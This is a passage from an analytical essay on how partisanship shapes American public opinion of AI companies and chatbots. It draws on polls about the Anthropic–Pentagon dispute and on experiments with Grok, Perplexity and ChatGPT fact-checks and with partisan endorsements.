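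Name recognition depends heavily on which name the pollster uses. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 51% of adults had heard of "Grok (xAI / Elon Musk)", while only 15% of voters recognized xAI in the survey by Alvarez and colleagues. The surveys were three months apart and covered slightly different populations, but that cannot fully explain a 36-point gap. Many people seem to know Grok or Musk without knowing xAI. Recognition of Anthropic was about the same in the two polls, at 47% for the company and 51% for "Claude (Anthropic)".

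People can also accept what a leader says about AI without trusting him to manage it. In May, Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) quoted one of Musk's warnings about the dangers of AI to respondents. Many found the warning convincing, but a majority didn't trust Musk to manage the risk.

### Anthropic against the Pentagon

The clearest clash between an AI company and one party's leaders began in late February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline to allow the military broader use of Claude or lose a $200 million contract. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In early March the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

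Two polls taken about two weeks apart found very different partisan gaps. The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 adults on February 25 for a Washington think tank, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF). ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reported that 73% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans thought technology companies had a responsibility to limit how people use their products, even if the government disagreed. For *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), Change Research described the dispute to 1,541 registered voters between March 8 and 12 and asked whether they sided with Anthropic or Hegseth. Democrats chose Anthropic by 78% to 4%, while Republicans chose Hegseth by 62% to 14%.

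The ITIF poll also had questions between these two extremes, and the party gap grew as they got closer to the actual fight.

| Position | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies have a responsibility to set limits, even if the government disagrees (ITIF) | 73% | 65% | 8 points |
| Companies should be allowed to restrict uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons (ITIF) | 58% | 43% | 15 points |
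| Penalizing Anthropic is government overreach, among those aware of the dispute (ITIF) | 57% | 39% | 18 points |
| Oppose using emergency laws to make AI companies comply (ITIF) | 57% | 29% | 28 points |
| Side with Anthropic over Hegseth (Change Research) | 78% | 14% | 64 points |

The differences in the table are probably partly due to adding a partisan cue to a question that people would otherwise answer on principle. But nobody randomly assigned the wordings, and Hegseth's name is only one of several differences between the first row and the last. Morning Consult interviewed adults before the Pentagon's formal designation, while Change Research interviewed registered voters afterwards, when people had had two more weeks to hear what their party's politicians thought. The Change Research question also gave each side's argument, including Hegseth's view that AI companies have a duty to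 support national defense without conditions. Isolating the effect of a name requires a split-ballot experiment, like the one Verasight ran on a proposal by Bernie Sanders.

A Republican could also hold both views without contradiction. Companies may generally be entitled to set limits, but a company that takes $200 million from the military may have given up some of that right. Change Research found this argument common among the Trump voters who left comments. One compared Anthropic to a fork maker telling customers they can't use its forks right-handed. The argument may have produced their opinion or come afterwards, and they may not know which, since people can be wrong about what caused their judgments, as Nisbett and Wilson's students were about their ratings.

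It is also unclear how many people had a settled opinion. In the ITIF poll, 56% had heard little or nothing about the dispute, and only 12% had heard a lot. Two weeks later, 79% of voters in the Change Research poll picked a side after reading a short description. When a summary mentions an unfamiliar company and a well-known member of Trump's cabinet, people who know nothing else have a very good reason to choose a side based on party.

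Respondents to both polls said who should control a company's technology, not whether they thought it was safe. Someone could even side with Anthropic because they thought Claude was dangerous and feared what an AI-guided weapon might do.

### Anthropic's one-point gap

Anthropic had a party gap of only one point in the Harris ranking, compared with 12 points for OpenAI. Axios reported that Anthropic ranked 15th of the 100 companies and OpenAI 68th. Democrats and Republicans apparently thought equally well of Anthropic, which is strange given that they divided over it soon afterward.

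Timing is the simplest explanation. The Harris Poll (2026) collected its ratings between February 13 and March 3. Hegseth's deadline came late in that period, and the formal designation came at the very end or just after, so many raters must have answered before there was much of a dispute to hear about. If timing is the whole explanation, the next ranking should show a wide gap.

Chance could also explain part of the difference between Anthropic and OpenAI. Harris had about 325 people rate each company. If 140 of Anthropic's raters were Democrats and 140 were Republicans, and their scores had a standard deviation of 20 points on a 100-point scale, the margin of error on the party gap would be nearly five points. A real gap of five points could then produce a measured gap of one, but a real gap of 12 would be much less likely to. On these assumptions, chance could hide a modest party gap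 at Anthropic but couldn't explain the whole difference from OpenAI.

Harris also let people rate only companies they said they were very or somewhat familiar with. Alvarez and colleagues found in March that Democrats were 20 points more likely than Republicans to have heard of Anthropic. Republicans who felt familiar with it in February were therefore an unusual group, and may have included many programmers and other people who used Claude at work and liked it. The same rule applied to OpenAI, so familiarity alone doesn't make party gaps disappear. But 74% of voters had heard of OpenAI, so its raters were probably much more like the general public.

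Partisanship may still have affected views of Anthropic, because two opposing effects of about the same size could also produce the one-point gap. Republicans had warmed to AI companies in general by 2026, which should have improved their view of Anthropic, but the company's conflict with the Trump administration should have worsened it. John Gerzema, who runs the Harris Poll, told Axios that Anthropic was the exception among AI firms whose reputations had shifted to the right. His statement is consistent with this explanation, but also with the others.

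The one-point gap is poor evidence that politics doesn't affect opinions of Anthropic. It is a difference in general reputation scores, which combine six dimensions. The scores come from people who felt they knew the company, surveyed mostly before its biggest political fight.

### Who should judge whether a model is safe?

In June 2026, Verasight asked about another dispute between Anthropic and the government. This one was more relevant to safety than the Pentagon dispute because it was about whether a model was too dangerous to sell.

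Anthropic had held back its Mythos model because of its hacking abilities. On June 9 it released a public version, Fable 5, with what it described as cybersecurity safeguards, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* reports that three days later the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive against Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. DW reported that the order barred foreigners from using either model, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. In response, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone.

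Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to "jailbreak" Fable, or get around its safeguards. It said its own tests had found only a few minor, known bugs. Outsiders couldn't properly compare the two accounts because the government hadn't published its order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) pointed out. According to Dawn, a person close to Anthropic told reporters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that on June 13 David Sacks, until recently Trump's AI adviser, publicly accused the company of recklessness.

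Verasight interviewed 1,690 adults on June 18 and 19 and asked "who do you trust more to determine whether the model is safe". Thirty percent chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. Having no opinion was sensible because so little of the evidence was public, and those who did choose had to rely largely on source cues.

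Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reported that both Republicans and Democrats trusted the government more than Anthropic. Among Republicans, 38% chose the government and 9% chose Anthropic, or about four to one among those who picked a side. A partisan cue could easily explain the Republican result, since a Republican administration had just declared the model a danger. The Democratic result is harder to explain this way, because the government was Trump's and Democrats had preferred Anthropic to Hegseth by about twenty to one in March.

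The wording probably matters a great deal, because "Hegseth" refers to one official, whereas "the U.S. government" also includes career scientists and future presidents. Verasight also gave respondents an easy way to decline, and more than half did. Many of the Democrats who would have backed Anthropic if pressed may be among them.

But the subject was different too, and many Democrats think judging safety is the government's job. When Verasight asked who should generally have the final say in disputes over AI safety, 53% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans chose the government. Only 9% of all respondents thought AI companies proposed regulations mainly to protect the public, while 43% thought they did so mainly to help themselves. A Democrat can support Anthropic's refusal to help with surveillance and still not want the company to judge its own safety.

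The Republican answers are also hard to explain by party principles alone. PBS reported that the administration had long taken a hands-off approach to AI but, after Mythos, gave security officials a much bigger role in checking models before release. Republicans who liked deregulation in 2025 and trusted federal inspectors over a private company in June 2026 may have been following their leaders. They may equally have changed their minds because a model was good at hacking, as the administration apparently did. Verasight's single survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

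### Party gaps that have little to do with party

Democrats and Republicans differ in education, age, sex and occupation, and any of these differences can produce a party gap by itself. Nicholas Bloom and Christos Makridis found that a party gap in AI use disappeared once they controlled for education, industry and occupation.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose 60% of graduates and 30% of non-graduates use AI at work, whatever their politics. If half of Democrats and 35% of Republicans are graduates, then 45% of Democrats and 40.5% of Republicans will use it. A newspaper could truthfully report that Democrats are more likely to use AI at work, but the gap would come entirely from the difference in education. Graduates in both parties would be equally likely to use it, and so would non-graduates.

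Education, however, probably explains little of the 20-point gap between Democrats and Republicans in awareness of Anthropic. Alvarez and colleagues found that people with postgraduate degrees were 26 points more likely to have heard of the company than people with only a high school education. Even if the Democrats had 15 percentage points more postgraduates than the Republicans, and 15 points fewer people in the lowest education group, that would account for only about four of the 20 points. Sex would narrow the gap, because men were about 12 points more likely to have heard of Anthropic and men lean Republican. Much of the gap is therefore probably political in some way. The survey ran from March 13 to 20, soon after the Pentagon's designation, and Democrats may have seen more coverage of a company standing up to Trump.

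Researchers can also control for too much. If Democrats distrust xAI because of what they hear about Musk on the news, comparing only Democrats and Republicans who watch the same news will shrink the gap in trust, and may make it look as if partisan cues don't matter. Education and occupation are safer controls, because people seldom choose either because of their party's view of AI.

Differences in use can't explain the current partisan gap in attitudes toward AI. In a survey from June and July 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 20% of Democrats and 19% of Republicans hadn't used AI in the past month, and the proportions of frequent users were almost equal too. Yet 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

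Annenberg also asked about AI's effects over the next ten years in several separate areas, which comes closer than most polls to distinguishing the meanings of "safe". On the environment, 58% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected harm, a gap of 21 points. The gap was 16 points on jobs, 12 on the accuracy of online news and information, and only nine on both children's safety online and personal privacy, where large majorities of both parties expected harm. Each gap has a margin of error of around seven points, so the exact order isn't reliable, but the parties do seem to disagree most about AI's effects on issues that already divided them. On privacy, the question closest to whether a system is secure, 74% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans expected things to get worse.

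## Experiments that reveal a chatbot's maker or political leaning

Several experiments vary what people know about a chatbot's maker or political leaning. They measure whether people believe the chatbot, trust it, expect to use it, or change their minds after talking to it.

### Grok and Perplexity as fact-checkers

On X, Musk's social network, users can tag a chatbot beneath a post and ask whether the post is true. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, collected 1,671,841 such requests in English from February to September 2025, sent to Grok or to Perplexity, a rival chatbot with its own account on the site. The requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. Even so, "is this true?" was the message users sent Grok most often in its first six months on X, according to Indicator's *Grok is this true*.

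People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the opposite was true of Perplexity. X's overall mix of users can't explain this difference, because people used both bots on X. But people don't always trust the bot they ask. A Democrat in an argument might tag Grok because a Republican opponent will find Musk's bot hard to dismiss, and some requests are jokes.

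Republicans don't seem to have picked Grok because it took their side. Both bots were more likely to rate a post as inaccurate if it came from a Republican-leaning account. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* found that Americans who judged various models' answers to contentious political questions thought Grok's were the most left-wing. Accuracy doesn't explain the choice either. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the humans agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. The choice of bot still affected what people learned, because when both bots rated the same post, one called it true and the other false 13.6% of the time.

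Renault and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment with 1,592 Americans to test how naming the chatbot behind a fact-check affects people's responses to it. They measured how much the chatbots' fact-checks changed the accuracy of participants' beliefs. Overall, the effects were about as large as those of professional fact-checkers in other studies. But Democrats and Republicans responded differently to a fact-check when they knew Grok had written it. Naming Perplexity did not produce this partisan difference.

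A split means that one party's beliefs moved more than the other's, presumably the Republicans' in this case. It doesn't mean that Democrats ignored Grok, and both parties may well have ended up closer to the truth.

Perplexity is a useful comparison because it also fact-checks claims on X. If the researchers had tested only Grok, the split might have meant that Democrats and Republicans react differently to any AI fact-check, or to any bot on X. The comparison is less useful for working out which fact about Grok causes the split, because the two bots differ in several ways. Perplexity has no leader comparable to Musk, and *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Language Models* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) describes it as the more neutral of the two. It is also less famous, and people can't divide along party lines over a name they don't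 recognize.

A detectable partisan split over Grok but not over Perplexity also doesn't prove that the two bots divide the parties differently. A convincing test would compare the two gaps directly. Suppose, hypothetically, that naming Grok produces a six-point gap between the parties and naming Perplexity produces a three-point gap, each with a margin of error of five points. Only Grok's gap is statistically significant, but the difference between the gaps is three points with a margin of error of about seven, so that difference is not significant.

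### Chatbots that share the user's politics

If ideological fit alone explains the split over Grok, an unfamiliar chatbot should produce a split too. *When AI is (not) in your camp* tested ideological fit in five preregistered studies with 3,293 people in the United States and Germany. In Studies 1, 2 and 4, conservatives trusted conservative chatbots more, and liberals trusted liberal ones more.

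Some of this evidence was correlational, and people who already like a chatbot may assume that it shares their views (a halo effect). A statistical analysis suggested that people trusted the chatbots with matching politics because they saw them as similar to themselves, but that analysis alone can't establish whether perceived similarity led to trust or the reverse. Studies 3a and 3b are more convincing because the researchers manipulated similarity directly. Greater similarity increased both trust in the chatbot and intention to use it.

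Study 4 also included a donation task with real consequences. Among participants who didn't know a particular charity, the bot's recommendation influenced what they did. Donations would be an unusually good outcome measure, since giving money away costs more than ticking a box marked "trust", but the analysis was exploratory and applied only to that subgroup. Researchers who test ten independent subgroups with no real effect have about a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" result at the usual 5% threshold. The result also doesn't show that people follow a bot's advice more because it shares their politics.

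People may favor a chatbot for agreeing with them without noticing that they do. In the first of two experiments in *Artificial Ideologies* (2026), 483 people talked to an AI assistant that either presented itself as neutral or shared their views on politics, race or gender. They rated the agreeing assistant as more objective than the neutral one, and this appeared to explain why they were more willing to let it make decisions.

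People who trust a chatbot aren't always persuaded by it. In the first experiment, conservatives were especially responsive to an assistant that shared their views on politics and race. In the second, 636 people talked to an assistant that either matched them or was neutral, and it argued against their view on a zoning measure before they voted. Its recommendation changed how liberals voted but had no effect on conservatives.

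He and colleagues measured the effect of fit on belief more closely. They built two unbranded fact-checking chatbots on the same OpenAI model and told one to reflect left-leaning principles and the other right-leaning ones. The left bot drew on outlets such as the Guardian and MSNBC, and the right bot on outlets such as Fox News and Breitbart. In the first of two studies, 412 people rated their trust in eight political headlines, half of them false. They then questioned one bot about four of the headlines and the other bot about the remaining four, and rated all eight again.

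The bots changed people's minds almost regardless of politics. When a bot correctly called a headline true, trust in the headline rose by an average of 0.93 points on a five-point scale, and when a bot correctly called one false, trust fell by 0.78. A bot that matched the participant's politics raised trust in true headlines only negligibly more than a mismatched one. The bot's politics mattered mainly for true headlines that were far from the participant's politics. A conservative, for example, would believe a true story that is good for Democrats somewhat less if a left-wing bot confirmed it than if a moderate bot did.

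In the second study, 293 other people could choose their bot. 88.8% of liberals chose the left-leaning one, and 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. People apparently prefer a fact-checker from their own side but mostly believe whichever one they get. The same could be true on X, where party strongly predicts which bot people ask.

These results are harder to reconcile with the Grok experiment, where responses did differ by party. People may infer much more from the name "Grok" than that a chatbot leans right. Participants in the headline study also had to question the bot and could see its sources, which gave them better information to base their judgments on than its politics. That would fit the earlier finding that information about a policy weakens the influence of party cues.

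### Warning people that ChatGPT is biased

Neither of the unbranded bots had a leader. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) came closer to testing leader reputation, because people in one version of the experiment were told about Sam Altman's politics.

They recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that academic economists generally reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each person discussed one such belief with ChatGPT (GPT-4.1) over three rounds. The researchers had instructed it to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without making anything up.

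Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants saw a blank screen. Another quarter read that AI systems can have biases, which their developers try to reduce. A third group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned against their own party, so Republicans read about progressive websites and Democrats read about conservative ones.

The final group read a firmer version of this partisan warning and some facts about Altman. Republicans learned that he had once compared Trump to Hitler and had donated $200,000 to help reelect Biden, and they saw a photo of him with Nancy Pelosi. Democrats learned about his $1 million donation to Trump's inaugural fund and his recent criticism of their party, and they saw a photo of him with Trump. DiGiuseppe and Robison used only true statements and genuine photos, which was possible because Altman's record includes something for each party to dislike.

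| What people read first | Average fall in agreement with the mistaken belief (0–4 scale) | Persuasion lost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.20 points | – |
| AI systems can be biased | 1.17 points | 2% |
| ChatGPT leans against your party | 0.93 points | 23% |
| ChatGPT leans against your party, plus Altman's politics | 0.86 points | 28% |

The strongest warning, which told people that ChatGPT was biased against them, removed a bit more than a quarter of its persuasive effect (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%), so most of the effect remained. The warning had a larger effect on complete changes of mind. Among people who strongly held the mistaken belief at the start, 34.4% of those who saw no warning reversed their view, compared with 22.1% of those who read the strongest warning.

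Adding Altman's politics made little detectable difference. It reduced the persuasion by a further 0.07 points, well within a margin of error of about 0.17. Even that small change may not be due to him, because the version that mentioned him also said the training data "causes" slanted answers, while the milder version said it "may cause" them. But these participants had also just read that his chatbot leaned against their party, so they may have learned little more from his donations. A group that read only about Altman would have shown the effect of his reputation alone.

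The warnings worked on both parties. Their effect looked larger among Democrats, but a difference that size could easily have arisen by chance (P = 0.40). Among people who read no warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think that ChatGPT was biased against them. The partisan warnings made both groups more suspicious, which largely removed that difference.

In the transcripts, people who read the strongest version of the warning wrote and argued more, and there was little sign that they had lost interest or simply dismissed what ChatGPT told them. DiGiuseppe and Robison think this pattern best fits motivated reasoning. But someone who has just learned that a source may be slanted has good reason to question it harder, much as Reader B had reason to discount a report from a company with a distrusted leader.

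Other results suggest that ordinary distrust is at least as likely an explanation as people defending their party's position. The warning reduced persuasion whether or not the mistaken belief was one their party favors. If people were defending their party, it should have had more effect when the party favored the belief. Strong partisans and people especially hostile to the other party didn't react detectably more than anyone else, but these subgroups were fairly small, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

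The strongest warning also slightly reduced people's trust in AI chatbots generally (by 0.10 standard deviations) and their willingness to use ChatGPT to challenge their opinions again (by 0.20). Some of the distrust evidently spread beyond ChatGPT, although the facts about Altman concerned only one company.

### Whether it matters that an AI wrote it

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, found little sign that telling people an AI wrote a message makes it less persuasive. A general wariness of machines should produce such an effect. In July 2024, they had 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message in favor of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing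 about the author.

Most participants believed the label they saw (94.6% for the AI label and 89.3% for the human label). The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale, and the labels did not significantly change this effect. Participants' party did not affect how they responded to the labels.

The AI label didn't detectably change the message's persuasive effect compared with no label. The estimated change was 0.11 points, with a confidence interval from a loss of 1.73 points to a gain of 1.96. The largest loss in that interval is about 18% of the effect, which is less than the estimated reduction from telling people that ChatGPT leans against their party. Compared with a human expert label, the AI label could have reduced the effect by up to 2.89 points, or about 30%, so the experiment can't rule out a substantial preference for human experts.

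The policies were also unusually uncontroversial, because Gallegos and colleagues wanted topics on which people were open to persuasion. Comparing their results with those of DiGiuseppe and Robison therefore doesn't separate the effect of the label from the effect of the topic. The second row of the table above avoids this problem by comparing two warnings on the same economic topics and with the same chatbot. A general reminder that AI systems can be biased barely reduced persuasion, while a partisan warning reduced it by 23%.

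Most other research also suggests that AI authorship alone does little to make a message less persuasive. A meta-analysis by Huang and Wang, which *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarizes, combined 121 experiments with 53,977 participants. AI and human sources had similar effects on attitudes and behavior, though AI was less effective at changing what people intended to do. In Hegemann's September 2025 experiment on 1,450 Republicans, fact-checks from an unnamed AI reduced engagement with misleading posts more than fact-checks from independent fact-checkers did. Attributing a fact-check to AI may even be an advantage with people who distrust the usual authorities.

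Pictures are an exception. In two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, warning labels on posts with AI-generated images reduced belief in the posts' claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. This makes sense because a picture is evidence of an event only if it is a real photo, while the quality of an argument for paying student athletes doesn't depend on who wrote it.

A named maker can therefore matter more than AI authorship, but it doesn't always. In *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (Hoq, Facciani and Weninger, 2025), 1,000 people rated the accuracy of political headlines. Some saw ChatGPT's assessment of each headline, while others saw a rating of the outlet's political bias from the service Ground News. ChatGPT's assessments had fairly similar overall effects across political groups, but Ground News was less persuasive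 to conservatives. The name "ChatGPT" didn't divide people the way "Grok" did, though people still reacted somewhat differently to ChatGPT's individual verdicts depending on whether the headline suited their side.

The most likely reason is that a chatbot's name divides the parties only once people link it to a political side. Most participants who read no warning in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment had no firm view of ChatGPT's politics, and the same seems to have been true of many Americans in 2025. If this explanation is right, the name "ChatGPT" could come to divide people as "Grok" does, even if the chatbot itself doesn't change.

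### What else the name "Grok" tells people

The name "Grok" may make people think of Musk, of X and the people who post there, of something offensive the chatbot once wrote, or of its developer's effort to make it "not woke". Any of these could divide Democrats from Republicans, so the split over Grok is not necessarily an effect of Musk's reputation.

A chatbot's past behavior and its leader's reputation differ in how reasonable they are as grounds for distrust. Someone who discounts Grok's fact-checks because of its past answers is using behavioral evidence, even if they remember it badly, while someone who discounts them because of Musk's campaign donations is relying on leader reputation. The experiment records both as the same reaction. If Democrats had read more about Grok's failures than Republicans had, the parties would react differently to its name even if nobody cared about Musk.

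Researchers could try to separate the effect of Musk's reputation from the effect of what people already know about Grok by varying the description, so that some people read about "a chatbot", others about "a chatbot made by xAI", and others about "a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI". Few voters have heard of xAI, so for most people the last two versions would differ only in Musk's name. But many people who read his name will guess that the chatbot is Grok, and everything else they know about Grok will also affect their judgments.

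A better approach is to name Grok to everyone and vary what they learn about Musk, as DiGiuseppe and Robison did with Altman. Some participants could read about his spending on Republican campaigns and others about his falling-out with Trump, both of which are true. Grok's record and its connection to X would then be the same for everyone. The main drawback is that most people already have an opinion of Musk, so a sentence or two may not change it much, and a small effect wouldn't show that his reputation is unimportant.

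A bigger limitation is that none of these experiments measured whether participants thought a chatbot was dangerous. Believing a chatbot's fact-check is closest to judging it accurate, and rating it as objective is close to judging it unbiased, but neither has much to do with whether it leaks private conversations or helps hackers. A Republican could believe all of Grok's answers about the news and still think that xAI is reckless.

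A chatbot can be less safe when people believe it. In He and colleagues' first study, when the bots called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell by 0.96 points, about as much as it rose when they correctly called one true. A user who distrusts a chatbot because of its maker's politics is at least partly protected from its mistakes.

Asking a separate question about each meaning of "safe" in the Grok experiment would show whether the name divides the parties only over political slant or also over leaked data and weapons.

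## Experiments on party endorsements and technology risk

People who react to the name "Grok" may be reacting to Musk or to the chatbot's own record. Experiments that attach a politician's name to a policy avoid this problem because only the name changes. Most of them measure support for a policy, though, and only a few, such as one on vaccines, measure how safe people think something is. An experiment on nanotechnology also measured how risky people thought the technology was, but it didn't mention a politician or party.

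### Bernie Sanders and the AI stock plan

In its June 2026 survey, Verasight also asked about a plan to make AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public. A random half of the respondents read that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed it, and the others read only that "a Senator" had.

| Answer | "a Senator" (849 people) | "Senator Bernie Sanders" (841 people) |
|---|---|---|
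| Strongly support | 21% | 24% |
| Somewhat support | 48% | 40% |
| Somewhat oppose | 20% | 21% |
| Strongly oppose | 12% | 15% |

Total support was 69% without Sanders's name and 64% with it. Among Republicans, the figures were 59% and 48%. The margin of error on the overall five-point fall is about five points, so chance could just about explain it. The 11-point Republican fall has a margin of perhaps eight to ten points, depending on how many Republicans saw each version, and is more likely to be real.

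Verasight reported that 82% of Democrats and 77% of independents supported the version that didn't name Sanders, but it hasn't published either group's figures for the version that did. Its full report breaks the answers down by age, not party. But if Republicans were between a third and 45% of the sample, their 11-point fall accounts for most or all of the overall drop, and support among everyone else combined changed by about two points or less. Sanders's name seems to have put off Republicans without attracting many new supporters. Support among Democrats already had little room to rise, and some of them may have guessed who the senator was.

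The age figures are a reason not to trust results from small groups too much. Support fell by 12 points among 18- to 29-year-olds but not at all among people aged 30 to 49, which is odd given Sanders's following among young people.

A Republican who changed their answer may not have just been following their party. The question described the plan in one sentence and didn't say who would run the fund or how it would use its votes, and Sanders's name is a decent clue to how he would settle those details.

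The name also mattered less than existing party differences. The gap between the parties was 23 points even when nobody was named, about twice the effect of the name on Republicans. The parties hardly differed on safety rules. Verasight found that 90% of Democrats and 88% of Republicans wanted companies to disclose their safety test results, and 83% and 80% wanted the government to be able to block the release of a risky system. Verasight didn't test either proposal with a politician's name attached, and few other experiments have randomly varied a partisan cue on AI policy, so we can only guess from research on other subjects how a name would affect support for such rules.

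### Following a leader in either direction

Geoffrey Cohen's *Party Over Policy* (2003) reports the classic experiment on party endorsements. Cohen showed students a welfare policy that was either generous or strict, and told some of them which party supported it. Without an endorsement, liberals preferred the generous policy and conservatives preferred the strict one. When told which party supported the policy, students mostly sided with their own party, almost regardless of its content. They also assumed different facts about the policy depending on who backed it. If the same happens with AI, a party's support for a chatbot could change what people assume the chatbot does, as well as whether they like it.

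Cohen's students denied that their party had influenced them, although they expected it to influence others.

The endorsements in that experiment were invented, but Barber and Pope (2018), in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, used real ones. Donald Trump had at various times taken both liberal and conservative positions, so they could truthfully tell some people that he held the liberal view and others that he held the conservative one. Strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, self-described conservatives and people who knew little about politics were among those most likely to follow him in either direction. If Republicans followed Trump only because he generally shared their principles, his liberal statements should have had little effect on them.

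This makes it more plausible that Republicans who trusted the government over Anthropic in June 2026 were following their leaders. But Barber and Pope measured opinions on policies, and a person who accepts Trump's view on a tax may still reject his view on whether a machine is dangerous. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?* notes that earlier experiments did not settle whether a party leader can change his supporters' opinions on every issue.

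### Why arguments can still work

Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand tested how people respond to a good argument against their own leader's position. Tappin and Rand describe the experiment in MIT's *Have we become too partisan to be swayed?* In September 2021, the three researchers asked more than 5,000 Trump-voting Republicans and Biden-voting Democrats about five out of 24 policy issues. Before each answer, people saw their leader's position, a message arguing against it, both, or neither. For example, some Republicans read that a Senate report had found waterboarding rarely produced reliable intelligence, and some of them also learned that Trump supported waterboarding.

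Learning their leader's position moved people towards it, as in earlier studies. But the opposing message moved people by a similar amount whether or not they knew that their leader disagreed with it. The pattern held across issues and demographic groups. In *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, Brailey and Kelly reproduced the main results and found that they survived several additional checks.

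A leader can have a large influence on people's opinions without making them deaf to arguments. Support for a policy can be written in the same form as the earlier equation for leaders and safety records:

$$S = a + bC + cM + dCM$$

C is 1 if people learn that their leader supports the policy, and M is 1 if they read a message against it. Suppose, with invented numbers on a seven-point scale, that a is 4.0, b is 0.6 and c is −0.5. Someone who sees only the leader's position goes up to 4.6, and someone who sees only the message goes down to 3.5. If d is zero, someone who sees both ends up at 4.1. The message moved that person down half a point, from 4.6, but it can look as though it had no effect because 4.1 is so close to the starting point of 4.0.

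Barber and Pope's experiment is about b. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand found that b is real but d is close to zero. If loyalty stopped people from taking in the message, d would be about 0.5 in this example, and people who saw both would stay at 4.6.

Cohen's result fits less well, because the party endorsement seemed to eliminate the effect of the policy's content. One possible reason is that students were using the content to guess which party supported the policy. A student could guess that a generous welfare policy came from Democrats, but no longer needed to guess once told who supported it. The report on waterboarding, by contrast, gave people a reason they couldn't have inferred from the parties' positions.

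MIT Sloan's *Americans are more receptive to counter-partisan messages than previously thought* (2023) acknowledges that different messages might have produced different results, and that the leaders' positions came without the justifications partisan media normally supply. A Republican who reads about a chatbot's failures online will probably also read several posts explaining them away.

The biggest obstacle to applying the result to AI companies is that Trump didn't write the Senate report, whereas xAI's published tests of Grok come from Musk's own company. The experiment is therefore a better guide to how people would treat an independent laboratory's results than a company's own.

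### Nanotechnology and solar geoengineering

Dan Kahan and colleagues (2009) studied risk judgments directly in an experiment on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. Most participants had heard little or nothing about it. Earlier polls had found that people who knew about nanotechnology tended to like it, so some researchers expected support to grow as the public learned more.

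Kahan's team gave some participants a short, balanced account of the possible benefits and risks and gave others none. Without the account, people with different cultural values made similar judgments. With it, people who favored individual freedom and traditional authority became more likely to think the benefits outweighed the risks, while people who favored equality and collective responsibility became more likely to think the risks outweighed the benefits. The earlier polls probably reflected the fact that people who like new technologies are also the ones who read about them.

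The account named no party or politician, so a technology can divide people without any partisan cue. The result also isn't clear proof of motivated reasoning, because readers have to decide how much each listed benefit and risk matters, and people who already trust industry to control its hazards will reasonably weigh them differently from people who don't.

AI doesn't seem to have split people in this way, at least on regulation. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 experiment in which 14,239 people in seven countries read a balanced account of AI's benefits and risks, then chose between hypothetical sets of AI rules. Rules that put safety ahead of innovation had a 12-point advantage, and people's position on a left-right scale didn't shape their preferences. People who saw AI as riskier favored safety more strongly. The comparison with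 nanotechnology is loose, because everyone read the account, a left-right scale doesn't measure cultural values, and averaging over seven countries could hide a difference among Americans.

People may disagree more about what a chatbot says than about its dangers. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, surveyed 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans about reasons for adjusting AI output. Accuracy and safety had the most support in both countries. Political ideology mattered more in the United States when the aim was to show the world as it should be. That aim is much closer to political slant than to physical danger.

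*Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* reports an experiment on solar geoengineering, the idea of cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight away from it. The experiment compared people who got information from someone in their own party with people who got it from someone in the other party. All answers are on a scale from 0 to 10.

| | Messenger from the other party | Messenger from own party | Difference |
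|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans' trust in the messenger | 3.04 | 4.07 | 1.03 |
| Republicans' support for geoengineering | 3.48 | 3.85 | 0.37 |
| Democrats' trust in the messenger | 4.51 | 5.77 | 1.26 |
| Democrats' support for geoengineering | 5.54 | 5.95 | 0.41 |

The messenger's party changed trust in the messenger about three times as much as it changed support for the technology. If the same is true of AI, polls about which executives people trust will overstate how much those executives affect opinions of their products.

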